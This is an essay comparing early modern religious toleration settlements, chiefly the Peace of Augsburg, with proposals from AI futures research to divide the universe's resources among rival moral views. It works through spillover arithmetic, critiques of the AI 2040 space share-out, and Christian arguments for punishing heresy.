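# Religious toleration settlements as precedents for dividing the future among views that condemn each other

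## What would it mean to divide the future among views that condemn each other?

A religious toleration settlement is a set of rules, agreed or imposed, under which communities that condemn each other's worship live side by side. Rulers and assemblies in Europe and the Ottoman Empire made many of these settlements between the Peace of Augsburg in 1555 and the Ottoman Reform Edict in 1856. Some kept the peace for generations, and others ended in expulsion or war. Their record is relevant to a much newer proposal from research on advanced artificial intelligence, which would give each moral view its own part of the universe, to be run according to that view.

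Dividing the future among views that condemn each other is difficult because people rarely limit their moral concern to their own share. People who think torture is evil think so wherever it happens, and a strict Calvinist in 1600 felt much the same about the Catholic Mass.

### A universe large enough to share

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue for sharing in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Once AI has automated the economy, they expect society's decision-makers to be millions or even billions of times richer than today. *How to make the future better*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the governance of space could matter partly because people could grab unowned resources within the solar system. Nobody owns other stars and galaxies either, and they are already separated by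 distance.

Wealth on that scale changes what people spend it on. People fairly soon have all the houses and holidays they want, but they may always want more happy beings, temples, or shrines to themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore expect most cosmic resources to go toward the preferences that are slowest to be satisfied, which need not be altruistic, let alone altruistic in the right way. If they are right, much of the demand for galaxies will come from people's ideologies.

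AI might also remove the usual obstacles to a bargain. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could let parties who do not trust each other make "iron-clad contracts", and huge numbers of AI delegates could look for deals at almost no cost.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the result with two groups. The larger group holds fairly ordinary moral views and wants a common-sense utopia, a future that most people today would recognise as very good. The smaller group accepts total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by their total wellbeing, so adding happy beings always makes a future better. The first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy. Each gets a future very close to the best it can imagine, and a suitable trade might achieve this even if one group were far smaller than the other.

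The example works because the two groups want different things from space. One galaxy is plenty for a common-sense utopia, while the utilitarians want as much space as possible and do not care where it is. But the example also assumes that neither side minds what the other does. The utilitarians can probably manage this, since giving up the Milky Way loses them the wellbeing from only one galaxy out of billions. The common-sense majority has to be more relaxed. Billions of galaxies would be filled with whatever yields the most wellbeing per unit of energy, which could be minds in undifferentiated bliss with almost no thoughts or desires, and the majority would have to feel that this is none of its concern.

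A second example in the same essay is closer to religion but still leaves out the difficulty of mutual condemnation. Annie and Bob both care about worship, but of different deities. Moorhouse and MacAskill use them to show that similar views can have little to offer each other. No single act worships both gods, so Annie and Bob cannot pool their resources, and each would gain more from a bargain with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob compete for resources, but Annie is not assumed to think that Bob's worship is an abomination that ought not to occur anywhere. If she did, Bob's temples would be bad in Annie's view even if they took nothing she could have used.

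### Condemnation and spillover in numbers

A view or community's *share* is the part of territory or resources it controls. A view *condemns* a practice if it holds that the practice is bad wherever it happens, even in places its adherents will never visit. *Spillover* is the loss or gain, by one view's standards, from what happens in another's share. A practice can cause spillover just by existing, whereas a factory's smoke harms the neighbours only if it reaches them.

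An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose two views divide eleven galaxies. View A values its first galaxy at 100 and any more at nothing. View B values each galaxy it holds at 10. If A gets one and B gets ten, A scores 100, the most it can get from any share, and B scores 100 out of a possible 110. So far, this is a smaller version of the Milky Way example.

Now let A condemn what B does, and count each of B's galaxies as a loss of 3. A's total is the value of its own share plus the spillover:

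100 − (3 × 10) = 70

That is tolerable. If A condemns B more strongly and counts a loss of 12 for each of B's galaxies, the sum becomes 100 − 120 = −20, and A would rather nobody had settled space. B has taken nothing from A in either version. A already had all it wanted from one galaxy, so a larger share would help A only by keeping B out of more galaxies.

More abundance makes things worse for A. If the universe grows to 110 galaxies, and A keeps its one while B gets the other 109, A's total falls from 70 to −227, even at the mild rate of 3 per galaxy. Abundance can turn a tolerable division into a terrible one for a view whose wants are modest and whose condemnation has no ceiling. If A's condemnation levelled off after, say, the tenth offending galaxy, A would stay at 70 however large the universe grew. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how each view's disapproval grows with the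 number of offending galaxies, which people seldom state precisely.

One remedy is a *floor rule*, a prohibition that binds every share. In the eleven-galaxy example with strong condemnation, a ban on B's worst practice might cut A's loss per galaxy from 12 to 3 and B's gain per galaxy from 10 to 9. A's total would then rise from −20 to 70, and B's would fall from 100 to 90. Most people would call that a good rule, but B might not, and B has no reason to accept it unless A can offer something in return or make refusal worse for B. Floor rules can also ban too much. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, a majority could ban things that it merely has no taste for but that a minority values highly.

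Spillover also exposes a view's holders to extortion. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. The threat works only because Bob condemns the mistreatment. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out such threats could wipe out most of the value of the future.

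### How *AI 2040* would share out space

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scheme of this kind as part of a long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In a forum thread about it, Toby Tremlett (2026) lists the named authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly, hold it at about the level of the most capable humans for some years, and allow superintelligence only in 2040.

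The division of space comes after that, in an epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team placed it there because they feared that discussing which type of auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

The plan starts from equality between persons. Everyone receives tickets that UmamiCuboid, a pseudonymous critic of the plan, estimates are worth in expectation one ten-billionth of the reachable universe. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, describes more of the design. Holders may trade their claims, including for assets on Earth, though the supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone can sell. It also suggests releasing the resources in stages, with a tenth going out at once,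 another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. Another suggestion is to reserve a tenth for people who behaved altruistically.

Trade would push shares given to individuals towards becoming shares for moral views, because people with a use for a thousand galaxies would buy from people without one. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* predicts that the buyers would be those who were already rich. It compares the design to the voucher privatisation of post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary citizens sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few owners soon controlled the companies. UmamiCuboid doubts that most people would sell, or that there is enough money on Earth to buy them out, and thinks some would keep their shares to have new beings worship them. Large holdings run on a single creed could arise through purchase or because believers keep their shares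 and settle together.

People would still care about the size of their shares. The LessWrong essay points out that a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times the usable energy of one, and living longer takes more energy, so the owner of one galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. This dispute over resources would exist alongside any dispute over what the neighbours are doing.

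Every owner would have to follow the same floor rules, a short list of universal rights that includes bans on slavery and torture. These rules are less definite than they sound. The supplement says that advanced AI might have to think hard to find their precise bounds, since someone must first define what counts as a negative experience. To enforce the rules, the supplement suggests that each probe sent to another star might carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stops colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) would extend the nightwatchman's duties to preventing astronomical suffering.

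Dividing the future assumes that anyone will respect property in galaxies. In *On owning galaxies*, Simon Lermen argues that expecting property rights to survive superintelligence is a failure of imagination, and that human extinction is a less strange outcome than people suppose. If he is right, claims to a share of the future are worthless and there is no division to argue about.

### The argument over "live and let live"

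In the online discussion that followed the plan's release, UmamiCuboid criticized the share-out. The commenter wrote that about a quarter of the world is Muslim, that many more people are fundamentalists of other kinds, and that others hold to some secular fanaticism, and asked whether it was wise to give them large fractions of the universe. The comment treats ordinary Muslims as a hazard alongside fanatics, which is close to how the confessions of sixteenth-century Europe regarded one another.

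Another participant replied that the scenario forbids slavery and torture and might add a right of exit from any share. UmamiCuboid objected that such laws were nowhere near sufficient and not well defined, and that even a share that obeyed them would waste most of the good that someone else could have done with it. Such waste is different from spillover. People with better plans for the universe would be disappointed to see half of it filled with harmless but pointless temples, but they would prefer an empty universe to one half full of something they abhor.

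The defender wrote that the obvious alternative to a liberal division is an all-out war of ideas for the future, with a bet that the winner turns out to be better than liberalism. People often fought wars over religion in which both sides thought the stakes were too high to let the other win, the defender argued, and agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other deals tried so far. UmamiCuboid denied that this was obvious, citing the withdrawal of American forces from Afghanistan, where leaving people alone was terrible for women, half the population. UmamiCuboid granted that the war had not been over religion, but said a person could reasonably have argued against leaving because it would cause great suffering. UmamiCuboid would rather let a well-aligned superintelligence decide, but admitted that this is harder to sell politically.

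Neither side's argument proves much. The defender makes a claim about the past that evidence can test, but doesn't specify which deals are being compared or by what measure. Some of the famous settlements were also much less liberal than "live and let live" suggests. The Peace of Augsburg left most princes free to fix the religion of their subjects, so it was chiefly the princes who could live as they chose. The Afghan example shows a harm of leaving but doesn't weigh it against the harm of staying. It does show that the holders of shares can be at peace with each other while people inside one of the shares live in misery, which a defence of live-and-let-live will miss if it looks only at wars avoided.

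### What toleration requires

Philosophers usually define *toleration* as leaving alone a practice one thinks is wrong. The tolerant party must have the power to interfere, or at least believe it could try with some hope of success. It must also have a reason to refrain that outweighs its objection without removing it.

Each part excludes something that people often call tolerance. People who have no objection are only indifferent, so the Milky Way example contains no toleration. A small sect under a hostile king does not tolerate the king's church, because it has no power over that church and can only endure it. The third part, the reason, is the most open of the three. It may be the damage a war would do, a belief that force cannot produce faith, respect for other people's consciences, or fatigue. When the only reason is that a truce serves each side's interest under the present balance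 of power, the arrangement is a *modus vivendi*, and it may not last if that balance changes.

People can tolerate something only if they have the power to stop it, and in space they may not. Forethought considers the possibility that defence is much easier than attack between stars, in which case the rest of the universe might be unable to stop even a colony that was producing suffering on an enormous scale. Its neighbours would then be enduring the colony rather than tolerating it, whatever they felt about it. Toleration would be possible only before the probes left, while somebody could still refuse permission, or afterwards for whoever controlled the nightwatchmen.

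A settlement can exist without toleration on every side. A strong ruler can impose one on communities that would fight if they could, and the weaker community in a settlement often just endures it. The table lists six of the best-known cases with their dates.

| Year | Settlement | Communities it covered | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1555 | Peace of Augsburg, Holy Roman Empire | Catholics and Lutherans | Broke down in the Thirty Years' War, from 1618 |
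| 1573 | Warsaw Confederation, Poland-Lithuania | Nobles of several Christian confessions | Eroded from the mid-seventeenth century |
| 1598 | Edict of Nantes, France | Catholics and Reformed (Calvinists) | Louis XIV revoked it in 1685 |
| 1648 | Peace of Westphalia, Holy Roman Empire | Catholics, Lutherans and Reformed | Lasted until the Empire's end in 1806 |
| 1689 | Toleration Act, England | The Church of England and most Protestant dissenters | Parliament later extended relief to other groups |
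| 1856 | Reform Edict, Ottoman Empire | Muslims and the recognised Christian and Jewish communities | Promised equality in place of an older, unequal order; the Empire ended in 1922 |

### What a precedent can show

*Carving up the future*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks to a precedent other than religious peace, the treaty by which Spain and Portugal partitioned the non-Christian world. They did so within fifteen months of Columbus's return in March 1493, without maps, without agreement on whether he had found a new continent, and without giving the people whose lands they divided any say. The treaty is a good parallel for dividing the future in haste and ignorance, but a poor one for dividing it among views that condemn each other, because the two crowns shared a faith and quarrelled only over who should get what.

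The religious settlements are valuable as evidence mainly because they were made between communities that thought each other damnable. A single durable case is enough to refute the claim that such communities can never live under common rules. Failed settlements are useful too, since they show which clauses the parties fought over and what happened when one side grew stronger or a new confession appeared that the rules did not cover. Historians can also trace provisions, such as a fixed reference date for the ownership of churches, from one treaty to the next and see whether they helped.

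We cannot use these cases to estimate the odds that a division of the future would last, because there are few of them, they influenced one another, and the ones that lasted draw more attention than truces that fell apart within a few years. Most followed long wars, so it is hard to separate the effects of the rules from the effects of exhaustion. Believers eventually died, their children might not keep their faith, and people who hated their own territory could often move to the next. Settlers with AI to keep them faithful to a creed, living millions of light-years from the nearest alternative, might have none of these sources of change. Catholics and Protestants also read largely the same scriptures and agreed that murder and theft were wrong, whereas people with opposing views of the far future might not even agree on which beings can suffer.

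## Why did Catholics and Protestants treat each other's worship as their own business?

Christians who favoured punishing heretics believed that false worship hurt people, including many who took no part in it. Catholics and Protestants inherited the same arguments for this belief and used them against each other. They argued that heresy harmed the heretics, the people they misled, the children they raised, God, and the whole community, which God might punish for tolerating it. A border protects people from only some of these harms, so how well dividing territory could satisfy these Christians depended on which harm they feared most.

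### Forcing people for their own good

The classic defence of religious coercion came from Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa. His opponents, the Donatists, shared most of his doctrine but had split from the Catholic church about a century earlier in a dispute over a bishop of Carthage. In *Letter 93*, written in 408, Augustine admitted that he had once opposed using force against them. He had thought Christians should win by argument alone, because threats would fill the church with people pretending to be Catholics.

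Augustine's colleagues used examples to change his mind about coercing Donatists. His home town had been entirely Donatist until its people converted for fear of the emperor's laws, which threatened Donatists with fines and exile, and they now loathed Donatism. Converts elsewhere said they had long suspected that the Catholics were right, but had stayed Donatist out of habit or fear of violent neighbours. Augustine thought that using fear would be tyranny unless people were also taught, but that teaching alone would rarely break a habit. He compared the Donatists to a man delirious with fever and running to his death, whose friends ought to tie him down and could expect him to thank them later.

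This evidence is weaker than Augustine thought. People who had converted under threat had good reason to tell a bishop they were grateful, and those who were pretending were unlikely to admit it. But Augustine also argued from what was at stake. Some Donatist extremists threatened to kill themselves if the authorities pressed them, and in *Letter 185*, written about 417, he asked whether love should abandon everyone to the eternal fires of hell to spare a few people the brief fire of a furnace. Anyone who believes that hell is eternal and that force sometimes saves people from it will find it hard to name a penalty too harsh to justify.

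### Protecting everyone else

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, was more worried about the heretic's neighbours. In *Question 11. Heresy* of his *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent translation), he compared heretics to counterfeiters. Rulers executed forgers for corrupting money, which only supports bodily life, so he thought they had more reason to execute heretics for corrupting the faith, which gives life to the soul. He said the church should first warn a heretic twice, out of mercy. If the heretic persisted, it should give up hope of converting him, turn to the salvation of others, and hand him to a secular court for execution.

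Aquinas's example was Arius, a priest in fourth-century Alexandria who denied that Christ was fully God. Aquinas quoted Jerome, an early Christian scholar, who called Arius a spark that set the whole world on fire because nobody put it out in time. The church had the same worry about heretics who repented and then relapsed. It would let them do penance again, which might save their souls, but would not save them from execution, because they might infect others with heresy and their escape would encourage imitators.

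One weakness of the comparison with forgery is that people can assess a sermon and reject it, whereas a forged coin cheats them because they cannot tell it from a real one. Aquinas's argument requires ordinary believers to be poor judges of doctrine and the church to be a good one, and Protestants disputed that the church was a good judge.

Children were the hardest to leave alone because they had not chosen their error. Augustine complained that many people were Donatists only because they had been born among them. Yet Aquinas set limits on intervention, holding that Jews and pagans, who had never accepted Christianity, must not be forced into it. If their children missed salvation for want of the sacraments, he argued, the danger fell on the parents, who had a duty to provide them (aquinas.cc). When Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685, however, he ordered that French Protestants'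 future children be baptised by Catholic priests and raised as Catholics.

### The burning of Servetus

Michael Servetus, a Spanish physician, denied the Trinity, the doctrine that God is three persons in one. The authorities in Geneva, where John Calvin led the Reformed clergy, burned him at the stake on October 27, 1553. According to Christianity Today (1986), Calvin asked the judges for a more humane death, and they refused.

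Even Servetus accepted part of the case for killing heretics. During his trial, he accused Calvin of falsely charging him with teaching that the soul is mortal. According to an old history of Protestantism reproduced by EGW Writings, he said that if he had published such a thing "to infect the world," he would condemn himself to death.

Calvin defended the execution in print early in 1554, arguing mainly from God's honour. In a passage translated in CCEL's *Calvin's Defence of the Death Penalty for Heretics*, he wrote that God commands believers to set aside even love of family when his glory is at stake, since otherwise God is "defrauded of his honor". Some of Calvin's friends feared that the burning would encourage Catholics to go on killing Protestants in France.

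Theodore Beza, then a young professor of Greek in Lausanne, wrote a longer defence the same year. He was answering Sebastian Castellio, a scholar in Basel who had compiled an anthology against persecution. According to Panetta's *Heresy and Authority in the Thought of Théodore de Bèze* (2022), Castellio had objected that coercion does not convert heretics. Beza replied that its purpose was instead to avenge God's glory, deter others and stop false ideas from spreading. Castellio also warned that a wicked ruler could use the same power against true Christians. Beza conceded this, but said that God had known the danger when he commanded rulers to punish heresy.

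The historian Alexandra Walsham, in *Charitable Hatred*, writes of an "Augustinian consensus on persecution". Panetta thinks the label fits Beza badly, because Beza used Augustine selectively and built much of his case on law. The two men differed greatly on at least the purpose of punishment. Augustine wanted to cure heretics and tried to check in his home town whether they had been cured, whereas Beza wanted to restore God's honour, and nobody can check whether an execution has done that.

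### Punishing a city for its heretics

People also feared that God might punish a heretic's neighbours. Early modern towns thought of themselves as small versions of the whole body of Christians, according to History News Network's *Benjamin J. Kaplan*, which summarises his book *Divided by Faith*. Townspeople believed that God's favour could bring a good harvest and his anger a famine, so a household that tolerated heresy next door was putting its own food at risk.

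Massachusetts acted on this belief in 1675, during a disastrous war with Native Americans. The Massachusetts General Court's *At a Sessions of the General Court held at Boston* begins by calling sickness and war God's just judgment on the colony. The legislators looked for the sins responsible and found many. One was men's long hair, as American Heritage's *1675 Three Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago* (2025) recounts. They also thought Quaker meetings provoked God against the colony, and they could do something about those, so they ordered the arrest of people caught attending.

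A war also preceded the expulsion of the Polish Brethren, a Protestant group that rejected the Trinity. According to Hillar, in *From the Polish Socinians to the American Constitution*, supporters of the expulsion justified it by citing King John Casimir's vow to the Virgin Mary to avenge the group's blasphemy. The king made the vow while fighting a Swedish invasion. Ochmann (1979), in *Sprawa ariańska na sejmach 1661—1662 r*, records that the Polish parliament banished the group in 1658 and 1659 and excluded it from a general political amnesty. That exclusion suggests suspicion of treason mattered as well as fear of God.

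Some Reformed communities even suspected heretics of praying for disasters. Anabaptist Historians' *Praying to the Lord Against the City?* describes pastors' reports that Anabaptists, who baptised only believers old enough to choose, were praying for disease, famine and war to strike their neighbours. The Anabaptists denied it.

### Which harms stop at a border

The table sorts these harms by what happens when the heretics live somewhere else.

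| Who is harmed | The harm | Does distance reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The heretic | Damnation | No |
| People the heretic might mislead | Damnation through preaching or bad example | For people at home, yes, if preachers and books stay away; for people living near the heretic, no |
| Children raised in error | Damnation through no choice of their own | No, and each generation adds more |
| God | Dishonour | No |
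| The community | Disorder, plague, famine or defeat | Yes, if God punishes only the place that permits the sin |

A Catholic who mostly feared riots and plague could live with a Protestant principality fifty miles away. But moving the Protestants away did not help a Catholic who grieved for every lost soul, and letting them flourish made things worse, just as view A in the galaxy example lost more with every galaxy that view B settled.

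But people can think a practice terrible without thinking it their job to stop it, and Beza firmly distinguished the two. Panetta shows that he treated heretics as "domestic enemies" who attacked the Protestant church from within. Jews, Muslims and Catholics were outside it, so he thought a Protestant ruler should mostly leave them to God unless they tried to draw Protestants away, defied the ruler's lawful orders or committed some notorious blasphemy. "By what right," Beza asked, "would the magistrate assail foreign subjects?" He thought a ruler could defend true religion with the sword at home, but that nobody should spread it by war.

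So Beza, who wrote one of the fullest Protestant defences of killing heretics, could in principle have accepted a division of territory. He thought the Mass was just as idolatrous abroad, but that a Protestant ruler had no duty to prevent it there. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to divide territory among views that condemn each other, though the belief was also convenient for Beza, because the Catholic king of France was a neighbour.

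Augustine's version of the duty was harder to confine to one territory. He argued in a letter to another Donatist that baptism had marked the man as one of Christ's sheep, so the church had to bring him back whether he liked it or not. On this view, a Protestant who moved to a Protestant country still carried the mark of baptism, and the church still had to bring him back.

Even people who accepted Beza's limit could believe that agreeing to a settlement was itself a sin. The Christian Century's review of Kaplan's book notes that many believers thought tolerating false worship was a kind of blasphemy, and quotes the Puritan Daniel Cawdrey, who called toleration "the last and most desperate design of the Antichrist." Someone who believed this might ignore heretics abroad but still refuse to sign a treaty that gave them a right to be there.

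The other problem was deciding how much territory a ruler had to keep pure. A German prince might say his duty ended at the edge of his principality, while the emperor could claim that his covered the whole Empire. The more power a common authority has over all the shares, the harder it is for it to treat what happens in one of them as none of its business.

### Lands, tithes and votes

Doctrine also decided who held property and power. The church held large estates, collected tithes (nominally a tenth of what people produced), and ran courts that dealt with marriages and wills. Three of the seven princes who elected the Holy Roman emperor were archbishops, so a change of religion could change who ruled the Empire. People with little interest in theology could therefore care a great deal about which church won.

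Street violence also targeted property. Palmitessa's *The Prague Uprising of 1611* describes mobs plundering monasteries when foreign troops led by a Catholic bishop invaded the city. But religion was not only a cover for greed, since the Massachusetts legislators had no monasteries to seize and Geneva did not burn Servetus for his land.

Worldly stakes were often easier to bargain over than souls. Henry VIII of England had closed the monasteries, and private buyers had ended up with much of their land. When his daughter Mary I brought England back under the pope in 1554, Parliament was willing to accept the pope's authority but not to return the land, so his representative agreed that the owners could keep it. The pope gave up property that his church considered stolen to recover a kingdom's souls, which he valued more.

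### How the claims faded

Penalties for heresy softened before the beliefs behind them disappeared. According to CCEL, most Catholics and Protestants approved of executing obstinate heretics until the end of the seventeenth century. England abolished burning for heresy in 1677. An older biography of Servetus on Project Gutenberg describes how burning gave way to prison, banishment, fines and social ostracism, which also declined slowly. Changes in law are easier to date than changes in belief, and a government may stop burning heretics because it is too much trouble while still believing they will go to hell.

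Fear of collective punishment weakened considerably during the eighteenth century, at least among educated people. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1781 that a neighbour who believed in twenty gods, or none, "neither picks my pocket nor breaks my leg." According to History News Network, Kaplan thinks most Europeans a century earlier would have found this unthinkable. But Kaplan also argues that toleration declined between about 1550 and 1750, so the fear did not fade steadily. Part of his explanation, according to First Things' *Via Negativa*, is that preachers and writers increasingly defined their own church by its contrast with the others. Ciesielski traces Poland's new limits on non-Catholics in the early eighteenth century partly to famine, plague, and invasions by Lutheran and Orthodox armies.

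Evidence probably did little to refute the fear that God would punish a town for tolerating heretics. Plague struck sixteenth-century Nuremberg about every eleven years (Murphy, *Introduction*), so any town that tolerated heretics would soon have a disaster to blame on them. Towns that expelled their heretics had plagues too, but preachers could blame those on other sins. The prosperity of the Dutch Republic, where several faiths worshipped with varying degrees of freedom, was harder for persecutors to explain, though they could say that God was delaying the punishment.

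The claim about God's honour was even harder to test against evidence, and traces of it stayed in law for much longer. England and Wales abolished the offence of blasphemy only in 2008. Belief in damnation has lasted too, and many Christians still think that people outside the faith are lost. The biggest change is that few of them now think governments should do something about it, an idea that Castellio, Pierre Bayle and John Locke had all attacked.

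## What did the Peace of Augsburg settle, and why did it break down?

At Augsburg in 1555, the Catholic and Lutheran rulers of the Holy Roman Empire agreed to stop trying to suppress each other's religion, though almost all of them still believed that governments should suppress heresy. The Empire was a loose union of several hundred principalities, church territories and self-governing cities under an elected emperor. The princes, prelates and cities with seats in its assembly, the Diet, were known as the *imperial estates*, and they had been quarrelling over Martin Luther since 1521. Emperor Charles V defeated the leading Lutheran princes in 1547, but a revolt in 1552 cost him most of what he had won.

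Kohnle's *Augsburger Religionsfrieden 1555* says that Charles refused to take responsibility for a peace with the Lutherans, so his brother Ferdinand embraced it in his place. Schorn-Schütte's *Freiheit und Toleranz* (2011) adds that princes of both confessions had a reason to compromise because they opposed the growth of the emperor's power.

The Diet put off the question of whose doctrine was right because the delegates could not resolve it in the time they had. Ferdinand's opening sections, translated in University of Oregon's *Resolution of the Imperial Diet of Augsburg, 1555 [Excerpts]*, recall more than thirty years of failed attempts at a lasting peace.

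Both sides still condemned each other's religion. Wolgast (2010), in *Reichstag und Religion*, reports that Konrad Braun, chancellor to the bishop of Augsburg, opposed any peace that let Protestants keep and spread their "damned doctrine". Envoys of Ottheinrich, a Lutheran prince, wanted freedom of worship for ordinary subjects, but only Protestant ones, because in their view a Christian ruler could not permit "public idolatry".

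### What the rulers promised each other

The core of the peace was a mutual promise of non-aggression. In §15 the emperor and the Catholic estates promised not to make war on any estate over the Augsburg Confession, the Lutheran statement of belief of 1530, or to force any estate to abandon it. In §16 the Lutheran estates promised the same to Catholics and agreed to leave their rents and tithes alone.

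The promise to the Lutherans protected their worship both where rulers had already established it and where it "may hereafter be established" (*The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, translation in German History in Documents and Images). A secular prince could therefore still convert and make his territory Lutheran too. The rulers of the Palatinate and Baden-Pforzheim began open reformations in 1556, after decades of unofficial change in the parishes (Kohnle, *Kurpfalz, Baden und der Augsburger Religionsfrieden*).

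Under §17, the peace covered only Catholics and Lutherans, and excluded the Reformed and the Anabaptists, among others. Heckel (2007), in *Vom Religionskonflikt zur Ausgleichsordnung*, thinks this followed from the logic of the agreement, though it looks like two large churches protecting their privileges. Catholics and Lutherans still shared a belief in the Trinity, and they wanted to defend what remained of their common faith so that they could one day reunite.

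Under §23, estates also could not draw each other's subjects to their own religion or protect them against their lord. This kept foreign preachers out of a ruler's territory, but it stopped a Catholic who feared for the souls of Saxons from sending missionaries to them.

Under §24 of the Peace, subjects who could not accept their ruler's religion could sell their property and leave with their families, after paying the customary taxes and, if they were serfs, the price of their freedom. Wolgast calls this a first step towards individual religious freedom. It was a small step, since a family that could not find a buyer or pay the fees had to stay and conform. The Palatinate's representative had argued that a real peace should not bind consciences at all, but the other estates would not agree.

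Free imperial cities, which had no prince over them, had a different rule. Where both religions already worshipped publicly, §27 required that both continue and barred each from trying to abolish the other's worship. Szepesi describes the cities as carrying this out unevenly. Their residents had to live close to worship they opposed, which most princes faced only across a border.

Historians often sum up the settlement as *cuius regio, eius religio*, "whose the rule, his the religion". The phrase is not in the text, but was coined decades later by Joachim Stephani, a law professor at Greifswald. Brady, in *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*, dates it to 1586, though his note to a translation of a later imperial edict gives 1612. Heckel calls the formula imprecise, and it leaves out the mixed cities, the right to emigrate, and the lands of the church, which caused the most trouble.

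### Who would keep the church's lands?

Many Catholic bishops and abbots were also princes, with territories and seats in the Diet. If one of them became a Lutheran and kept his lands, he could marry, found a dynasty and take the territory out of the Catholic church for good. Lutherans thought he should have the same freedom as any other prince. Catholics replied that a bishop held his lands only because he was a Catholic bishop.

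The two sides "could not come to an agreement", as §18 records, about what should happen when a prelate left the Catholic church, so Ferdinand decided it on the emperor's authority. Under that section, known as the *ecclesiastical reservation*, the prelate lost his office, lands and income at once, and those entitled to elect his successor had to choose a Catholic.

Wolgast reports that the Lutherans prepared a formal protest but did not go through with it. When they appealed to their consciences, Ferdinand answered that he had a conscience too. He said that he and the emperor had swallowed "many sour bites" to grant the peace, and that the Lutherans could now eat a little bite themselves. The envoy of Saxony reminded his Lutheran colleagues that in thirty years they had never been so close to peace.

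§19 covered lesser church property. Lutheran rulers had closed monasteries in their territories and used the income for churches, schools and charities. They could keep what they had taken by the time of the Treaty of Passau in 1552, and the Imperial Chamber Court, one of the Empire's two supreme courts, had to refuse any lawsuit about it.

Section 19 had no explicit rule for monasteries that rulers closed after 1552. Catholics inferred that these closures were illegal, since the date would otherwise have been pointless. Lutherans answered that Section 15 let them organize the churches in their own lands, now and in future, and that these churches included monasteries.

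### Ferdinand's declaration

The reservation protected Catholic rule over the church territories, but many of their inhabitants were Lutherans. On September 24, the day before the peace, Ferdinand signed a separate declaration, the *Declaratio Ferdinandea*, to protect some of them. It covered knights, towns and communities under church rulers that had long practised the Lutheran religion openly (*Declaratio Ferdinandea (24. September 1555)*, ed. Europäische Religionsfrieden Digital, 2013). Nobody was to force them to give it up until the two churches reached a final agreement. Wolgast sees the declaration as partial compensation for the reservation.

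One obstacle to Ferdinand's declaration was a clause in the peace that voided any declaration contrary to it. Ferdinand wrote into his declaration that the clergy had agreed, as a favour to him, to waive the clause in this case, but anyone who doubted the declaration could also doubt the waiver.

Ferdinand did not publish the declaration with the peace, and few people knew of it for almost twenty years. The original surfaced in Saxony in 1574, when Lutherans in the abbey territory of Fulda needed a legal argument against an abbot who was restoring Catholic worship. Catholic rulers refused to recognise the declaration because, as Brady explains, they saw it as a gross violation of their *right of reformation*, a ruler's right to decide the religion of his territory.

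Each side therefore rejected one of Ferdinand's two decisions because it had not consented to it, while relying on the other. The Catholics had the stronger legal argument, because the reservation was in the text the Diet had passed and the declaration was not. But they had also gained more, and a Lutheran could reasonably think that Ferdinand had offered the two decisions as a package.

### Words that both sides could sign

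Wolgast finds that the negotiators deliberately left some wording unclear so that each side could be content for the moment while it waited for a chance to impose its own reading.

Heckel's main example is §20, which "suspended" the authority of Catholic bishops over Lutherans in matters of belief and worship. Both sides agreed that a bishop's court could no longer try a Lutheran pastor for heresy, but they disagreed about why. Catholics held that the church's law against heresy remained valid and that rulers were only refraining from enforcing it. Lutherans thought the law had never been valid, because it contradicted the Bible. Both could accept "suspended" because it limited what bishops could do without deciding which side was right about the law. The negotiators of 1648 kept the word for the same reason.

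The peace treated property in a similar way. Heckel points out that it regulated only who possessed church land, not who owned it. Both confessions believed the land belonged to the one true church, and each believed it was that church.

The peace was easier to sign because §25 made it provisional. The estates were to keep it until Christians reunited, but if every attempt at reunion failed, it would stay in force anyway, as an "eternal peace". Reunion looked unlikely even in 1555. Heckel thinks historians are wrong to dismiss the talk of it as empty piety, because each side could justify granting heresy a right to exist only as a temporary concession that prevented a worse disaster and kept open the hope of converting the other side.

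This clever drafting probably made the peace possible, but it left the peace a *modus vivendi*, which a ruler could feel free to abandon once he had won a war. Heckel describes how Catholic hardliners and moderates argued over this point in the following decades, disagreeing about how great the emergency still was. Protestants who followed the debate had good reason to wonder how long their rights would last.

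From the 1580s, influential Catholic jurists taught that the peace was a narrow exception to the ordinary law against heresy and that Catholic church law should fill its gaps. On that view, almost every doubtful case went against the Protestants.

### The vote of Cologne

The reservation mattered most in the lands of the three archbishops who helped to elect the emperor. In 1582 one of them, Gebhard Truchsess von Waldburg of Cologne, announced his conversion to Protestantism. He then married and tried to keep his lands. The electors of Saxony, Brandenburg and the Palatinate were already Protestant, and a fourth would have given Protestants enough votes to choose a Protestant emperor. Catholics who might have put up with another Lutheran duchy could not accept a Protestant majority among the electors.

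The cathedral chapter, the body of senior clergy that elected the archbishop, replaced Gebhard with Ernest of Bavaria in 1583. Bavarian and Spanish troops fought for Ernest, while the Palatinate and the Dutch rebels helped Gebhard. The Lutheran electors of Saxony and Brandenburg sent him no armies, partly because they distrusted his Calvinist friends, and by 1588 he had lost.

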